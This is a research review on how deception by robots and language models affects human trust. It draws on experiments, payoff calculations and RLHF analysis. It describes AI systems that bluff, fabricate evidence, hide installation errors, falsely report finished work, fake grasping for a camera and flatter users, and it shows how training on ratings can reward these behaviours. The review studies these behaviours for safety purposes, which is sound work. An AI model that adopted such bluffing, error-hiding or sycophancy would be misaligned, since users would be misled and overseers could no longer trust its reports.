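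Trust can also affect what people accept as evidence of ability. The Battleship viewers saw the game for themselves, but someone judging a program that reports passing all its tests has to decide whether to believe the report. A rater who has caught the program lying may discount its real successes too.

### When the robot is supposed to help

The Battleship robot was playing to win. In two experiments where a robot's job was to advise people, trust and perceived capability fell together.

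One is the memory game, which Rossi, Esposito and colleagues (2023) describe in more detail in *ERROR*. The robot tracked the cards a player had turned over to suggest the next one. It gave 20 people honest suggestions. For the other 17, it made 20% of its suggestions wrong on purpose. The researchers kept this share low so that people would not dismiss the robot as broken.

The misled players trusted the robot's reliability less (p = 0.011) and had less faith that it would succeed at things it had not tried (p = 0.046). The published test results imply effect sizes of about 0.9 and 0.7. Some of the players did not realize that the robot had meant to deceive them.

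In the other experiment, most people did see a plot. In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people bet chocolate coins on which of three face-down cards was the ace. Two robots looked like desk lamps. The "dealer" shuffled the cards and played against the person, and the "advisor" pressed a button to recommend a card. The advisor was right in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, double-or-nothing round, it recommended the right card again to half the participants. It recommended the wrong card to the other half, and then the two robots turned to each other and made the same cheerful movement.

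The researchers did not ask directly about cheating, so participants could have called the wrong advice a mistake. Of the 24 people who received the wrong advice, 18 brought up the robots' intentions in interviews, and 16 of those described deliberate deception. One said, "It was their plan all along."

These participants rated the robot advisor as less competent than the control group did (p = 0.02). They also rated it as less warm, although the published test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.08, not the reported 0.05. Heimann Saadon and colleagues contrast the lower competence ratings with the Battleship result and suggest that participants felt too betrayed to give the robot credit for anything.

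The robot advisor may have lost credit for simpler reasons. Its wrong advice had just cost people all their winnings, and a robot that made an honest mistake might have lost as much credit. Deceiving the player also meant failing at its job, which was to give good advice. People made a similar judgment about a scientist who fabricated data.

Deception also harmed attitudes toward robots in general, not just the two lamps. The deceived group was more negative than the control group on all three parts of a questionnaire about robots, although the groups had held similar attitudes a few days earlier. The differences were large for interacting with robots and for robots' influence on society (both p < 0.001, with effect sizes a little above 1), and smaller for emotions in interactions with robots (p = 0.03). In interviews, 15 of the 20 deceived participants who talked about robots in general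 were negative, compared with 1 of 22 in the control group.

Participants answered right after losing, and Heimann Saadon and colleagues caution that the effect may be temporary. If it lasts, though, one deceptive system could make users trust honest ones less.

### Which deceptions people condemn

People condemn some deceptions more than others. Rosero and colleagues asked readers of their three stories how much they approved of the robot's behavior, how they would justify it, and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

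| What the robot did | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Called it deceptive | Gave a common justification | Said someone else was deceptive too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon | +23 | 55% | 58% | 21% |
| Complained of soreness it could not feel | −39 | 55% | 27% | 25% |
| Secretly filmed a house guest | −75 | 73% | 24% | 80% |

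Most readers of the Alzheimer's story defended the lie as a way to spare the woman's feelings or prevent harm. Opinions still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points. Readers who defended the complaining robot usually said it was trying to bond with its coworkers. Some readers defended the filming as a precaution against robberies, which the story had mentioned, but 58 of the 161 said nothing could justify it.

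Readers often held people responsible for the filming, and 111 named the owner or manager of the house. A user who discovers that a robot has hidden something may therefore lose trust in whoever deployed it, and a questionnaire about the robot would not measure that loss.

These ratings measure approval, not trust, and the stories differ in much more than the type of deception. Secret filming, for example, invades someone's privacy whether or not a robot does it. *It Is the Way You Lie* (Rossi, Falcone and Rossi, 2024), which used a game with 63 participants, found that trust suffered most from a different type of deception, in which the robot faked a capacity or internal state. The type of deception alone probably doesn't determine how much trust a robot loses.

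### Can a kind lie raise trust?

There is good evidence that some lies between people increase trust. In experiments published in 2015, Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer found that people playing a trust game handed over more money to someone who had told a prosocial lie, which is a lie that benefits someone else, than to someone who had told a selfish truth. This happened whether they had been lied to themselves or had only watched.

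When Levine and Schweitzer separated kindness from honesty, kindness affected trust far more, so people seem to have trusted the liars for their good intentions, not for lying. Trust researchers such as Esterwood and Robert divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Levine and Schweitzer found that prosocial lies raised trust in a person's benevolence but lowered trust in their integrity. The loss of trust in integrity would matter to someone who needs accurate information more than kindness.

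Winkle and colleagues (2021) looked for similar effects with robots that encouraged people to exercise. Two of the robots made friendly conversation. One said it was pleased to meet the person, and the other claimed to share their exercise preferences. People rated both higher for expertise, goodwill and trustworthiness than a robot that did not socialize, and they exercised more with them. But most participants either did not consider the friendly robots deceptive or found the deception acceptable, so the study doesn't show that catching a robot in a lie raises trust. Friendly conversation without any false claims might have worked just as well.

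In a 2016 experiment by Shim and Arkin, a robot made a happy, surprised gesture to encourage older people during a mental and physical task, even when they gave wrong answers. The false praise reduced their frustration but did not improve their performance. Participants trusted feedback from the robot more than feedback from a screen, but that comparison is between two ways of delivering praise, not between false praise and honest feedback.

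The whack-a-mole referee deceived players to keep the game close. *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment* reports that some players liked the idea once they knew about it, while others lost interest, mostly because it seemed unfair. According to Esposito and colleagues, trust rose when players went from the dishonest referee to the honest one and fell when the order was reversed. Learning about the lies did not make players less willing to play again.

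Even a warning about well-meant deception can reduce trust. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) describes an experiment with displays that self-driving vehicles use to communicate with people outside. Participants who knew that a display might deceive them trusted it significantly less than participants who didn't know, whether or not it actually deceived them. A general warning like this about a usually honest system makes people doubt its true messages as well as its false ones.

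### Apologizing for a lie

Once people have caught a robot lying, an apology seems to recover only part of the trust. Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) tested this in a driving simulation with 20 people in person and 341 online. A robotic assistant falsely warned the driver about police. At the end of the drive, people found out that the warning had been false, and the assistant responded in one of five ways:

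- It did not apologize.
- It apologized without admitting that it had lied.
- It admitted the lie and apologized.
- It apologized and explained why it had lied.
- It apologized emotionally.

The lie influenced many participants. Esposito and colleagues report that 45% of those in the laboratory and 31% of those online followed the assistant's advice about their speed. The laboratory participants said they thought the assistant knew more about the situation than they did. The review adds that only 11% of drivers without an assistant exceeded the speed limit. That would mean the warning made speeding more common, so the figure probably refers to drivers who kept to the limit.

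Trust fell after all five responses, but accounts conflict on which worked best. According to the review, the apology without an admission left trust significantly lower than the other responses did in the online experiment. Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, announced that this apology limited the damage best. The reviewers may have misread a smaller change in trust as a lower level of trust.

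If the university's account is right, a vague apology probably works because people assume a robot's false statement is an error unless the robot admits to lying. Mistaking deception for error protects their moral trust in the robot but gives them a wrong idea of what it is likely to do next.

In the largest study in the review, with 1,565 participants, robots justified their actions by referring to what they wanted. This reduced both moral blame and the loss of moral trust. The reviewers classify such justifications as deceptive too, because the robot only pretends to want anything.

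Most other research on trust repair concerns errors rather than lies, and its findings about denial conflict. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three violations, no strategy fully restored people's belief in a robot's ability or integrity, and denial consistently worked worst. But in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people who trusted a delivery robot had a 0.88 probability of still trusting it after a failure if it denied the mistake, and 0.74 if it gave a long explanation. Denial may work as long as people believe it, and they may believe it less each time the robot uses it. The delivery study advises against denial when the robot is at fault.

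Once people had lost trust in the delivery robot, the probability of restoring that trust was only 0.10 with a long explanation and 0.04 with an apology and a promise. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

### Checking more or using the system less

A person who has lost trust in a system can check its work or stop using it. Checking limits the harm from deception while keeping the system's benefits, whereas stopping ends the harm but also gives up the benefits.

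A made-up example shows how the choice might depend on the cost of checking. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points to a user, and accepting a wrong answer costs 10. Doing the job without the system is worth 4. Checking costs 2 points and always exposes a wrong answer, after which the user does the job alone. If p is the probability that the system is right, the average payoffs are:

- 20p − 10 for relying on the answer
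- 6p + 2 for checking it
- 4 for doing without the system

The user should rely on the system when p is above about 86%, check its work when p is between 33% and 86%, and do without it when p is below 33%. If checking loses the user 5 points, it is never the best choice, and the user should switch directly from relying on the system to abandoning it when p falls below 70%. By this logic, deception should lead to more checking only when checking loses few points and the user still has some trust in the system.

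Most of the robot experiments show only whether people used the robot less. In the memory game, people who received more wrong suggestions accepted fewer of them. People with low trust in the delivery robot tended to prefer manual control. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which involved errors rather than deception, 90% of people were willing to try again after one failure and 63% after two.

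Some of the people the two lamps had tricked said they would be more careful in future. One planned to "keep in mind that I might get played." During the game, however, only one person in each group had tested the advisor's recommendations. Nobody followed up with the participants to see whether they became more careful.

The closest evidence on checking comes from Levine and Schweitzer's research on human liars. In their game, a player either relies on another person's claim or pays to verify it. People were less willing to rely on someone who had told a prosocial lie. Players could not walk away, so the game cannot show how many would have preferred to stop dealing with the liar.

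## Do people overrate an AI system when they do not notice the deception?

Unnoticed deception can make an AI system seem more capable, because people often judge quality from signs such as a confident tone, a detailed explanation or a report that the tests passed.

Experiments with both people and language models suggest that false signs of quality mislead people easily. But most of the language model experiments measured whether people believed particular answers, not how capable they thought the system was, and some can't distinguish deception from honest mistakes.

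### Bluffing about things that don't exist

*New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence* (Dolan, 2021) describes two studies by Turpin and colleagues with 1,017 participants in total. Participants rated how well they knew ten concepts. Six were real, such as general relativity, and the researchers had made up four, including "subjunctive scaling" and "neural acceptance". Some participants then wrote the most convincing explanation they could of each concept, inventing one if necessary. Other people rated how accurate and satisfying the explanations seemed and, in the second study, how intelligent the writers seemed.

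Writers who explained the invented concepts more convincingly seemed more intelligent to readers. They also scored higher on tests of vocabulary and abstract reasoning, so readers were partly right about the writers' intelligence, even though they were wrong to find the explanations accurate.

Psychologists call this kind of writing bullshit, which is communication meant to impress without concern for the truth. It differs from lying because a liar believes the statement is false. But *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* explains that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought bullshitters intend to deceive people about what they are doing. The writers in Turpin and colleagues' study were trying to make invented explanations believable, so their bluffs count as deception here.

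The studies can't separate bluffing from a general talent for explaining things. *Bullshit and Intelligence* (2021) argues that readers may have responded to the writers' language and reasoning skills, which would also make an honest explanation of a real concept look clever. Skill at deception may also depend on the task. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* cites a study in which 55 people each told two true stories and one false one, and their intelligence was unrelated to how often they fooled raters.

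The researchers had also told everyone to bluff. People who claimed to know the invented concepts without being told to were no better at explaining them, and more intelligent people made such claims less often. A convincing bluff may therefore be a worse guide to intelligence outside the laboratory, where people choose whether to bluff.

### Answering a different question

A speaker can also mislead an audience by answering a different question from the one the moderator asked. Rogers and Norton tested this in *The Artful Dodger*, across four studies with 1,139 people. Participants watched or listened to a mock political debate in which the second speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. The moderator had asked about health care in some versions of the debate and about illegal drugs in others.

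In the first study, 85% of people who heard the health care question remembered it, but only 45% of those who heard the drugs question did. Most of the rest thought the moderator had asked about health care.

In the second study, people rated how much they liked and trusted the speaker and how honest and capable he seemed. His average score, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 3.46 when he answered the question he was asked and 3.28 when he dodged the drugs question. That difference was not significant, although the published figures are compatible with a drop of up to about half a point. The score fell to 2.75 when the moderator had asked about the War on Terror, which made the dodge much more obvious. The average combines perceived capability with moral trust, so it can't show which of them fell.

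Rogers and Norton suggest that people did not penalize the speaker for dodging the drugs question because they did not notice the dodge. Their data support this only partly, because people who remembered the question rated the speaker about the same as people who had forgotten it (r = 0.08). Perhaps some who remembered it thought health care was a reasonable answer.

The third study tested dodging and fluency separately. The speaker scored 3.31 when he fluently answered the question he was asked, and 3.24 when he gave the same answer after being asked a different question. When he answered the right question but added pauses and "um"s, he scored 2.78, a much larger drop than dodging caused.

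### Confidence before and after the results are known

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, studied what happens when people discover that someone's confidence was unjustified. They had 444 people choose a partner for a task of guessing emotions from photographs. One candidate was confident and the other cautious. Half the participants read the candidates' estimates of how they had done in a practice round. The other half watched videos in which actors talked about their backgrounds and conveyed confidence or caution only through posture, gaze and voice.

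Participants rated how much they wanted to work with each candidate and how much they trusted each one to do well, then rated them again after learning that both had scored below average.

| Average rating (1–6) | Before the scores | After the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in writing | 4.39 | 2.80 |
| Cautious in writing | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Confident in manner | 4.12 | 2.82 |
| Cautious in manner | 3.07 | 2.45 |

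Both candidates had done equally badly, so the confident one's early lead of more than a point came from self-presentation alone. The candidate who had claimed in writing to be better than most people lost that lead once participants saw the scores, and 60% chose the cautious candidate. But the candidate who had only acted confident stayed ahead, and 67% still chose him. Tenney and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the study with 201 people.

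Their explanation is that a confident manner is deniable, because the person never made a specific claim. In a later experiment, a confident manner did backfire when it clearly referred to a claim people could check.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments in which a mistake damaged a witness's overall credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. The British Psychological Society describes the second experiment, in which 103 people compared conflicting accounts of a car accident. They believed the confident witness more at first, but after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about something else that day, they believed the uncertain one more.

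These experiments don't distinguish sincere overconfidence from deliberate exaggeration. An overconfident candidate or witness may believe the claim, and none of the results required anyone to lie.

### Why honest errors are still relevant

An observer who doesn't notice that a statement is false can't react to why it is false. People who miss the error should rate the same false answer, in the same words, equally whether the system was deceptive or simply wrong. Experiments on confident mistakes can therefore show how much an unnoticed falsehood raises a rating.

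They are less useful for predicting how often it will happen. Honest errors occur wherever a system lacks knowledge or skill, including places where they are easy to spot, whereas deception that a designer or training process selected because it works will tend to occur where observers are least likely to notice it.

Fluent writing can raise an AI system's ratings even when its answers are true. To separate the effect of fluency from the effect of deception, an experimenter has to compare true and false answers that are equally fluent.

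### Misleading explanations from a language model

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) came close to doing this. Its 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they received feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong, but the researchers revealed this only at the end. Some participants saw just a label, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

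The researchers produced misleading explanations by giving GPT-3 the wrong verdict and having it complete the sentence. These did not differ significantly from the honest explanations in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so those features probably don't explain the results.

A misleading label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a misleading explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, Danry and colleagues report corresponding falls in belief of 1.72 and 0.72 points. But their regression includes interaction terms, so these two figures may measure the difference between the effects on true and false headlines. If so, the actual falls would be about 1.0 and 0.4 points.

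Misleading explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest explanations did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the misleading explanations were better arguments. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after honest feedback, but down three after misleading feedback.

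One of the paper's trivia examples also appears to have the answer backwards. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This doesn't affect the results for headlines.

The experiment provides good evidence that people accept false explanations, but not that they overrate the system that produced them. Participants answered questions about the system's ability, benevolence and integrity at the end, after everyone had received both honest and misleading feedback, so their answers can't show how each kind of feedback affected the system's perceived ability.

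Newer models can also mislead people when instructed to. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can persuade people of conspiracy theories through conversation. Here too, the main outcome is people's beliefs about the world, not their opinion of the model.

### Confident wording and wrong answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old models now.

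The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. They used a statistic called the AUC to measure how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

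The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60, so the explanations failed to convey much of the available information about which answers were doubtful.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. Part of this overestimate may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They selected similar numbers of questions at different levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% and 55% of the multiple-choice questions right. People who expected the models to be as accurate as they were on the full set of questions would have overestimated them here.

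Longer explanations made the problem worse by making people more confident in answers but no better at telling which were right. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. Length is a matter of presentation, so it would help an honest system as much as a deceptive one.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) isolated the effect of confident wording by hiding the answers. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all bilingual in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI system's response, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the system or look up the answer themselves.

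In English, people relied on strongly confident openings 66% of the time. To estimate how often this would lead them astray, Rathi and colleagues multiplied that figure by the share of strongly confident answers that were wrong in a separate test:

| English answers | Confident answers that were wrong | Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 24% |
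| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 25% |

Whether a 66% reliance rate is too high depends on how accurate the model is. GPT-4o's confident English answers were right 89% of the time, so someone using that model might reasonably have relied on them more often. The same rate would be harder to justify for the smallest Llama model. Participants did not know which model, if any, had produced the words, so they could not adjust their reliance to its accuracy.

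The researchers also found that people relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones, even when the Japanese wording expressed doubt. People may have discounted the hedging because it is more common in Japanese. A warning may therefore be less effective in some languages than in others.

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people read plain statements as confident, and human-like language such as empathetic remarks can lead them to attribute more agency and competence to a system. If Tenney and colleagues' findings about people also apply to text, a model that states its answers plainly may lose less credibility after a mistake than one that writes "I am sure", but this would need testing.

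Confident errors remain common in newer models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) finds that current models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

But a model that gives a confident wrong answer isn't necessarily concealing doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence signals typically separate right from wrong factual answers with a score of 0.70 to 0.85 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. In one of its examples, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% would also discard more than half of the correct ones. Concealment is more plausible when the model's internal confidence in an answer is low but its wording is certain. Even then, the mismatch might be a habit of style that nobody selected in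 order to mislead.

### False reports of finished work

How much false reports of finished work inflate a system's standing depends on how many of them the overseer catches. Suppose a system completes a share p of its tasks and reports success on all of them, and the overseer catches a share d of the false reports. The system will then appear to succeed at this rate:

p + (1 − p) × (1 − d)

| False reports caught | Apparent success of a system that completes 40% | Apparent success of a system that completes 80% |
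|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 75% | 55% | 85% |
| 100% | 40% | 80% |

A weaker system gains more from deception because it has more failures to hide. It could even appear more capable than a better system that is honest. Suppose an honest system completes 60% of its tasks and admits the rest, while a deceptive one completes 40% and claims to have completed them all. The deceptive system will look better unless the overseer catches at least two-thirds of its false reports.

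This calculation assumes that catching one false report doesn't make the overseer doubt the others, which is probably unrealistic. If the weaker system makes 60 false reports and the overseer has an independent 5% chance of catching each one, the overseer has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The overrating should therefore last longest when many people each judge a few outputs and don't share what they find.

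### What reduces the overrating

Feedback on errors can reduce overrating, as it did for the candidates who had stated their confidence in writing. But someone has to know the right answer, and the feedback comes after people have formed an opinion.

A system could instead admit uncertainty in advance. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". The researchers simulated an honest system by keeping only the trials in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those trials, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

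However, they did not answer more questions correctly. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so recognizing a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. On questions where they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Admitted uncertainty is probably more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites other experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved accuracy, trust, and satisfaction.

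Making an answer easier to check can also help people notice a dodge. The share of people who remembered the drugs question rose from 39% to 88% when Rogers and Norton kept the moderator's question on the screen, and to 69% when they instead told people in advance to watch for dodges. An overseer could keep the original request next to a model's output and compare them part by part.

Explanations also give people something to check, but this helps only if they examine the reasoning. Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines less when the misleading explanation did not logically support its conclusion (by 0.35 points, p = 0.02). A valid argument from false premises would pass this check, so overseers also need evidence for the premises.

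These experiments don't show how well expertise protects people when they judge questions in their own field. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading misleading explanations (p = 0.02). But they rated their own knowledge, and did so after seeing the headline. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference.

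*Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes three studies in which asking people to explain their reasoning made them less receptive to statements that sound profound but mean nothing. Explaining their reasoning had no effect on their receptiveness to scientific-sounding nonsense or fake news, which are closer to what a misleading language model might produce.

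More time might also help, although the language model experiments described here did not test this. Rogers and Norton had 48 people read the debate answer instead of following the debate live, and 94% correctly picked the health care question as the best fit. That suggests people can easily tell what an answer is about when they read it at their own pace. But these readers didn't have to remember the moderator's question, so their task was easier than spotting a dodge.

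## Does training on human ratings reward deception?

Training on human ratings can reward deception that raters don't notice. Experiments have shown language models becoming more misleading through such training, although the most detailed experiment used small models that are now old. There is no comparable evidence that training rewards deception that raters recognize.

### From a rater's choice to a model's behavior

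*Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of the training loop, which OpenAI and DeepMind developed for simulated robots and video games. The program starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behavior and picks the one closer to the goal, such as a backflip. The software then finds a reward function that fits the person's choices, and the program practices to earn more reward while the person compares new clips. Learning the backflip took about 900 of these choices and less than an hour of the person's time.

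For language models, raters compare written answers instead of clips. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and engineers fit the scores so that they predict the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%, and if A is two points ahead, it is 88%. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices. If raters pick a bluff over an honest admission of failure 80% of the time, the reward model learns to score the bluff about 1.4 points higher. It learns the same gap whether the raters had good reasons for their choice or were fooled by the bluff.

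Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this step, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores.

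Imagine a model that bluffs on 10% of the questions it can't answer and admits failure on the rest. With the gap of 1.4 points, training changes its behavior as follows:

| Training pressure (β) | Share of these questions on which the model bluffs |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 88% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. They make their mistake when they compare the answers, and training then amplifies it. Choosing among finished answers has a similar effect. If the untrained model writes ten answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be a bluff about 65% of the time.

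### When does bluffing pay?

A simpler example shows how much a model could gain by bluffing. Two models are each right 60% of the time. When they fail, one admits it and the other gives a convincing wrong answer. Raters approve 90% of right answers, 10% of admitted failures and 50% of convincing wrong answers.

- The honest model's approval rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%.
- The bluffing model's approval rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

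The honest model would have to be right 80% of the time to match the bluffing model's approval. A developer who looked only at approval would choose the bluffing model over an honest one that was right 75% of the time.

Now let raters catch some of the bluffs and approve none of those, while still approving half of the rest:

| Bluffs caught | Bluffing model's approval | Honest model's approval |
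|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 58% |
| 50% | 64% | 58% |
| 80% | 58% | 58% |
| 100% | 54% | 58% |

Bluffing no longer earns more approval than admitting failure once raters catch 80% of bluffs. If raters approved 30% of admitted failures instead of 10%, that threshold would fall to 40%. Developers can therefore reduce the incentive to bluff by asking raters to give more credit for admitting failure, as well as by helping them catch more bluffs.

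### A robot hand and two language models

In 2017, a simulated robot that OpenAI was training to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object to the people watching. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The robot did not need any concept of a viewer to learn the movement. Training kept the movement because it misled people, which is enough to count as deception in the sense used here.

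A program can also exploit the reward model without fooling anyone. DeepMind (2017) reported that this could happen when people stopped giving feedback early in training. In one game, a program learned to keep hitting the ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point, a problem anyone watching could have seen. The robot hand is more worrying because further ratings from the same camera angle would have kept rewarding the deceptive behavior.

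*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes language models more misleading to real people. The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers and did not tell the models to deceive anyone.

In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, an average of 34 per program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came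 from the model before or after training.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was trained to imitate people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The other, more general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had typically tried only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

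| Result of training | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than chance. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

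Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible raters can't explain the results. The raters also didn't try less hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540).

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but more convincingly afterwards. Before training, some of the invented evidence was nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. After training, one argument included made-up economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. The trained model was also less likely to start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. In the programming task, raters wrote three to five tests for a program, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One of these programs passed only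 26.8% of the full set of tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with an accurate reward, which they gave only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than with the inaccurate rewards. This is good evidence that those rewards caused most of the problem, since the training method was otherwise similar.

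The experiment is a limited test of whether ratings reward bluffing. The reading model had to argue for an answer, so raters never chose between a bluff and an honest admission that it didn't know. They also had too little time to read a passage that would take most people about 15 minutes, though many people who rate AI answers are similarly rushed.

In programming, the trained model's code was harder to read, which made it harder for raters to find errors. But no person read the code during training, so training could not have rewarded it for confusing readers. The confusing style was probably a by-product. Training did reward code for passing easy tests, and this misled raters who relied on easy tests themselves.

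The two models had about 7 billion parameters each and were far weaker than the systems people use in late 2026. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but training might teach it to disguise them better.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

More time would have helped the raters in that experiment, but it doesn't help when raters can't see the evidence. A person who rates a chatbot's summary of a web search, for example, usually hasn't seen the pages the chatbot read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

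The usual formula assumes that raters compare the real value of what the model did. Lang and colleagues instead assume that a rater considers everything that could have produced what they saw and averages the values, weighted by how likely each possibility seems. Under this assumption, training with unlimited comparisons finds the behavior that looks best to the rater, even if another behavior is better.

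In their main example, an AI assistant installs software, and the rater sees only a log file. The assistant can run a command in a way that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

Some invented values show how this rewards hiding errors. Suppose skipping the installation is worth 0 to the rater, a failure with a visible error is worth −3, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −4, because the user doesn't find out. If the rater thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability p, the log looks worth −4p, which is better than −3 whenever p is below 75%. So even a rater who thinks a hidden failure is 60% likely will prefer the silent log to the visible error, and training will teach the assistant to hide its errors.

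Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A model does it if, compared with an optimal model, it looks better to the rater and the rater overestimates it more on average. They also define overjustification, in which a model performs worse than it could in order to stop the rater from underestimating it. For example, a rater who doubts that a silent log means success may teach the assistant to print long, detailed logs that nobody wants.

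They prove that if training on partial views leads to behavior that looks best but isn't, that behavior must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The chosen behavior looks better than the best behavior but is worse, so the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less than the best behavior. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

The theorem suggests that telling raters to be more suspicious is an incomplete solution, because the AI can respond by wasting effort on impressing them instead of hiding errors. It doesn't show how often training goes wrong. Nor does it show that training always leads to deception when raters see only part of what the AI does, since the behavior that looks best to them is sometimes also the best.

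A more promising approach accounts for what the rater could not see. In four simple simulated cases, standard training failed to find the best behavior, but when Lang and colleagues gave the training method an exact description of the rater's beliefs, it succeeded in three. In practice nobody has such a description, and even a perfect one may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so nobody can tell from the rater's choices how much the rater would object to that setting.

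### Flattery and the GPT-4o episode

Raters can also misjudge an answer because they share its mistake. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's training data that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful.

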